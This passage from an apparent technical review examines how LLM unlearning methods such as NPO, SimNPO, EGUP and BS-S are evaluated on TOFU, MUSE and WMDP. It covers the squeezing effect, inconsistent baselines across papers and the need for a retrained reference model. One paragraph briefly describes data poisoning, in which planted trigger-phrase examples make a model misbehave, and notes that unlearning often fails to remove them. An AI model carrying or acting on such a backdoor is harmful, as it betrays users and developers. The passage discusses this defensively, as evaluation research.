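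The NPO family was also generally more resistant to *relearning*, which means fine-tuning the unlearned model on part of the forget set to recover the rest. RMU and its relatives resisted fine-tuning on unrelated tasks better. A benchmark that uses only one kind of attack can therefore favour one family. Fan, Wang and colleagues make this criticism of BLUR (2025), a benchmark with overlapping forget and retain sets, because relearning is the only attack it considers.

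### Where the suppressed probability goes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* that suppressing one wording of an answer moves much of its probability to other wordings of the same answer. They call this the *squeezing effect*.

Two examples from TOFU's 10 per cent task with Llama-3.2-1B show how scores can miss failed unlearning. When asked about the professions of an invented author's parents, a model trained with gradient ascent repeated the word "always". Its probability, ROUGE and truth-ratio scores, all defined so that lower is better, were 0.00. When asked which language another author writes in, an NPO model correctly answered "She mainly writes in English". Its probability score still fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and its ROUGE score from 1.00 to 0.20, because the recorded answer is a longer sentence.

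The second example is weak evidence on its own, since a model never trained on data about the author might also guess English. A better test compared NPO with retraining. Li, Wang and colleagues generated many answers from the initial model, sorted them by probability and had another language model judge how close each was in meaning to the recorded answer. The most probable answers were the closest. After unlearning with NPO, the model's answers were almost as close as these, and much closer than the retrained model's.

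The softmax explains part of this. If we treat the logits as freely adjustable, a gradient-ascent step of size $\eta$ lowers the recorded token's logit by $\eta(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability, and raises the logit of every other token $v$ by $\eta\,\pi_\theta(v)$. The stronger alternatives rise the most. For two alternatives $a$ and $b$, the log of their probability ratio changes by

$$\eta\,\big(\pi_\theta(a)-\pi_\theta(b)\big)$$

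so whichever is ahead pulls further ahead. NPO's weight changes the size of the step but not the direction.

Suppose that, when asked for Maren Tolvik's genre, the initial model gives "historical fiction" a probability of 0.72, "novels set in the past" 0.20 and "romance" 0.08. If unlearning lowers the first to 0.02 and the other two stay in the same ratio, they rise to 0.70 and 0.28. The model has then over-forgotten the recorded wording, "historical fiction", which has lost 97 per cent of its probability. But it has under-forgotten the fact, because it still gives the right genre 72 per cent of the time.

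Li, Wang and colleagues tracked these probabilities during training and found that the likely paraphrases gained probability at first under both methods. Their probabilities later collapsed under gradient ascent, along with all the others, but stayed high under NPO.

The proposed remedy also suppresses what the model would otherwise say. One version, BS-T, spreads the forget loss over the recorded token and the model's most likely tokens at that position. The other, BS-S, has the model write likely answers to the forget questions and adds them to the forget set. Suppressing likely answers could itself cause over-forgetting, because some of them are guesses that the retrained model would also make.

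The results don't show much of that. The "forgetting" columns follow OpenUnlearning's memorization score, where higher means less memorization. The utility columns combine model utility with fluency. All figures are for Llama-3.2-1B.

| | Forgetting, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forgetting, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Retrained | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
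| NPO | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| BS-S | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The paper treats the highest forgetting score as the best, which ranks BS-S above NPO on both tasks. Measured by distance from the retrained model, NPO is already as close as it can be on the 10 per cent task, and BS-S overshoots by 0.01. BS-S still improves utility on both tasks, and on the smaller one it is also slightly closer to the retrained model's level of forgetting. On WMDP, both methods reduced biology accuracy nearly to chance, but BS-S kept an MMLU score of 0.54, against 0.44 for NPO.

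### The same method in different papers

An improvement also depends on how well the baseline was run. The next table lists results for NPO with ordinary retain training on TOFU. The gaps are calculated from the p-values and the number of questions.

| Source | Model | Task | Forget quality | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 5% | 0.79 | 0.065 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 5% | 0.00008 | 0.225 |
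| Liu and colleagues | Phi-1.5 | 5% | 0.088 | 0.125 |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 10% | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 10% | $5\times10^{-10}$ | 0.23 |

The 0.088 that Liu and colleagues highlight isn't fairly comparable with Fan and colleagues' 0.79 because it comes from a smaller model, but their results differ even more on the same model. Different training settings are the most likely cause. Fan and colleagues searched over NPO's $\beta$ and retain weight, trained for up to 20 epochs on the 5 per cent task and kept the best-performing model. If they judged "best" by forget quality, they needed the retrained model to make that choice, so a developer without one couldn't have done the same.

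How much Liu and colleagues' EGUP seems to improve on NPO depends on the baseline. On the 5 per cent task with Llama-2-7B, EGUP reduced NPO's gap from 0.225 to 0.05. Fan and colleagues' version of NPO had a gap of 0.065, so EGUP's improvement over it is 0.015, or three questions in 200. EGUP may still be valuable if it makes NPO less sensitive to its settings, but this would not show that it beats NPO at its best.

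On MUSE News, the two papers report opposite results for NPO with a retain loss. Its PrivLeak was +108.9 (over-forgetting) for Fan and colleagues and −97.8 (under-forgetting) for Liu and colleagues, although the scores for retained knowledge were nearly identical, at 37.6 and 37.5. EGUP moved PrivLeak from −97.8 to +83.2. Liu and colleagues mark this as an improvement, and the score is about 15 points closer to zero, but the model went from strong under-forgetting to strong over-forgetting.

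Papers can also report different scores for the retrained model. In Dorna and colleagues' OpenUnlearning tests on Llama-3.2-1B, NPO's forgetting score of 0.52 overshot the retrained model's 0.31, while SimNPO's 0.32 nearly matched it. Li, Wang and colleagues used the same framework and a score built from similar measures. On the 10 per cent task, their scores for NPO (0.58) and SimNPO (0.35) were similar to those in OpenUnlearning, but their retrained model scored 0.58. By their figures, NPO matches the retrained model and SimNPO forgets far too little. The reason for the difference is unclear, and until someone explains it, neither result can settle which method forgets the right amount.

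### Reporting against a model that may not exist

Yoon and colleagues argue that every claim to have unlearned data should come with an explicit reference model that stands for "training without the forget set". They say researchers should describe where this model came from, report how far the unlearned model is from it, and judge the unlearned model's general ability against it as well. They accept ordinary scores such as ROUGE if they are used to compare the unlearned model with the reference.

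Data poisoning provides a clear test of whether an unlearned model behaves like the retrained one. An attacker plants training examples that make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger phrase, and the developer later uses an unlearning method to remove the examples' influence. A model retrained without them wouldn't react to the trigger, so the unlearned model shouldn't either. Yoon and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour.

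They also recommend relearning tests, again in comparison with the retrained model. The comparison matters because fine-tuning on a few forget examples could teach even a retrained model something about the rest, such as the usual form of an answer. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* instead treats less recovery as better, however low it falls. After an attack with 20 forget examples, Margin Calibration lowered the average ROUGE score on the other forgotten answers from 0.41 to 0.18. Fan and colleagues' retrained Llama-2 scored 0.39 without any attack. The comparison is rough because the attacked models are smaller and from the Llama 3 family, but 0.18 is probably well below what a model that never saw the data would score. The result is good evidence that the answers are hard to recover, but not that the model resembles a retrained one.

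Yoon and colleagues argue that the goal stays the same even if nobody can retrain a frontier model for each deletion request. They say researchers without a retrained model should either justify a substitute or describe their result as suppression. They suggest three substitutes, each of which has limits.

- **Repeating only the training stage in which the data entered.** TOFU and MUSE do this for fine-tuning, but for pretraining data the stage to repeat is the expensive one.
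- **Using a checkpoint saved before the data arrived.** This is cheap if the developer kept one. But the checkpoint also lacks everything the model learned afterwards, so a difference between the two models may have nothing to do with the forget set.
- **Retraining a smaller model.** This gives the right comparison for the wrong model, and the developer has to assume that the result carries over to the larger one.

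Some evidence supports the third option. In Li, Wang and colleagues' results, the retrained model's forgetting score on the 10 per cent task was 0.58, 0.57 and 0.57 for Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, so a small retrained model would have given nearly the right target for the largest one. But the authors in TOFU are invented, so larger models have no more information about them than smaller ones. With real subjects, a larger model has more information that could help it guess a forgotten fact, and its correct level of recall may be higher.

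Another objection is that a retrained model may not behave as people want. It can invent an answer in place of the forgotten fact, or it may have learned the fact from another source in the retain set. Yoon and colleagues accept both points. They regard refusal in such cases, which an operator may want, as a separate policy goal that needs its own test.

Most deployed models learned the data to be removed during pretraining, and no available substitute closely matches a model retrained without that data. A developer can still check that the model writes sensibly and compare its knowledge of neighbouring subjects with the initial model's. But if recall of the forget set falls from 80 to 10 per cent, the developer can't determine from those checks whether it should have stopped at 30.
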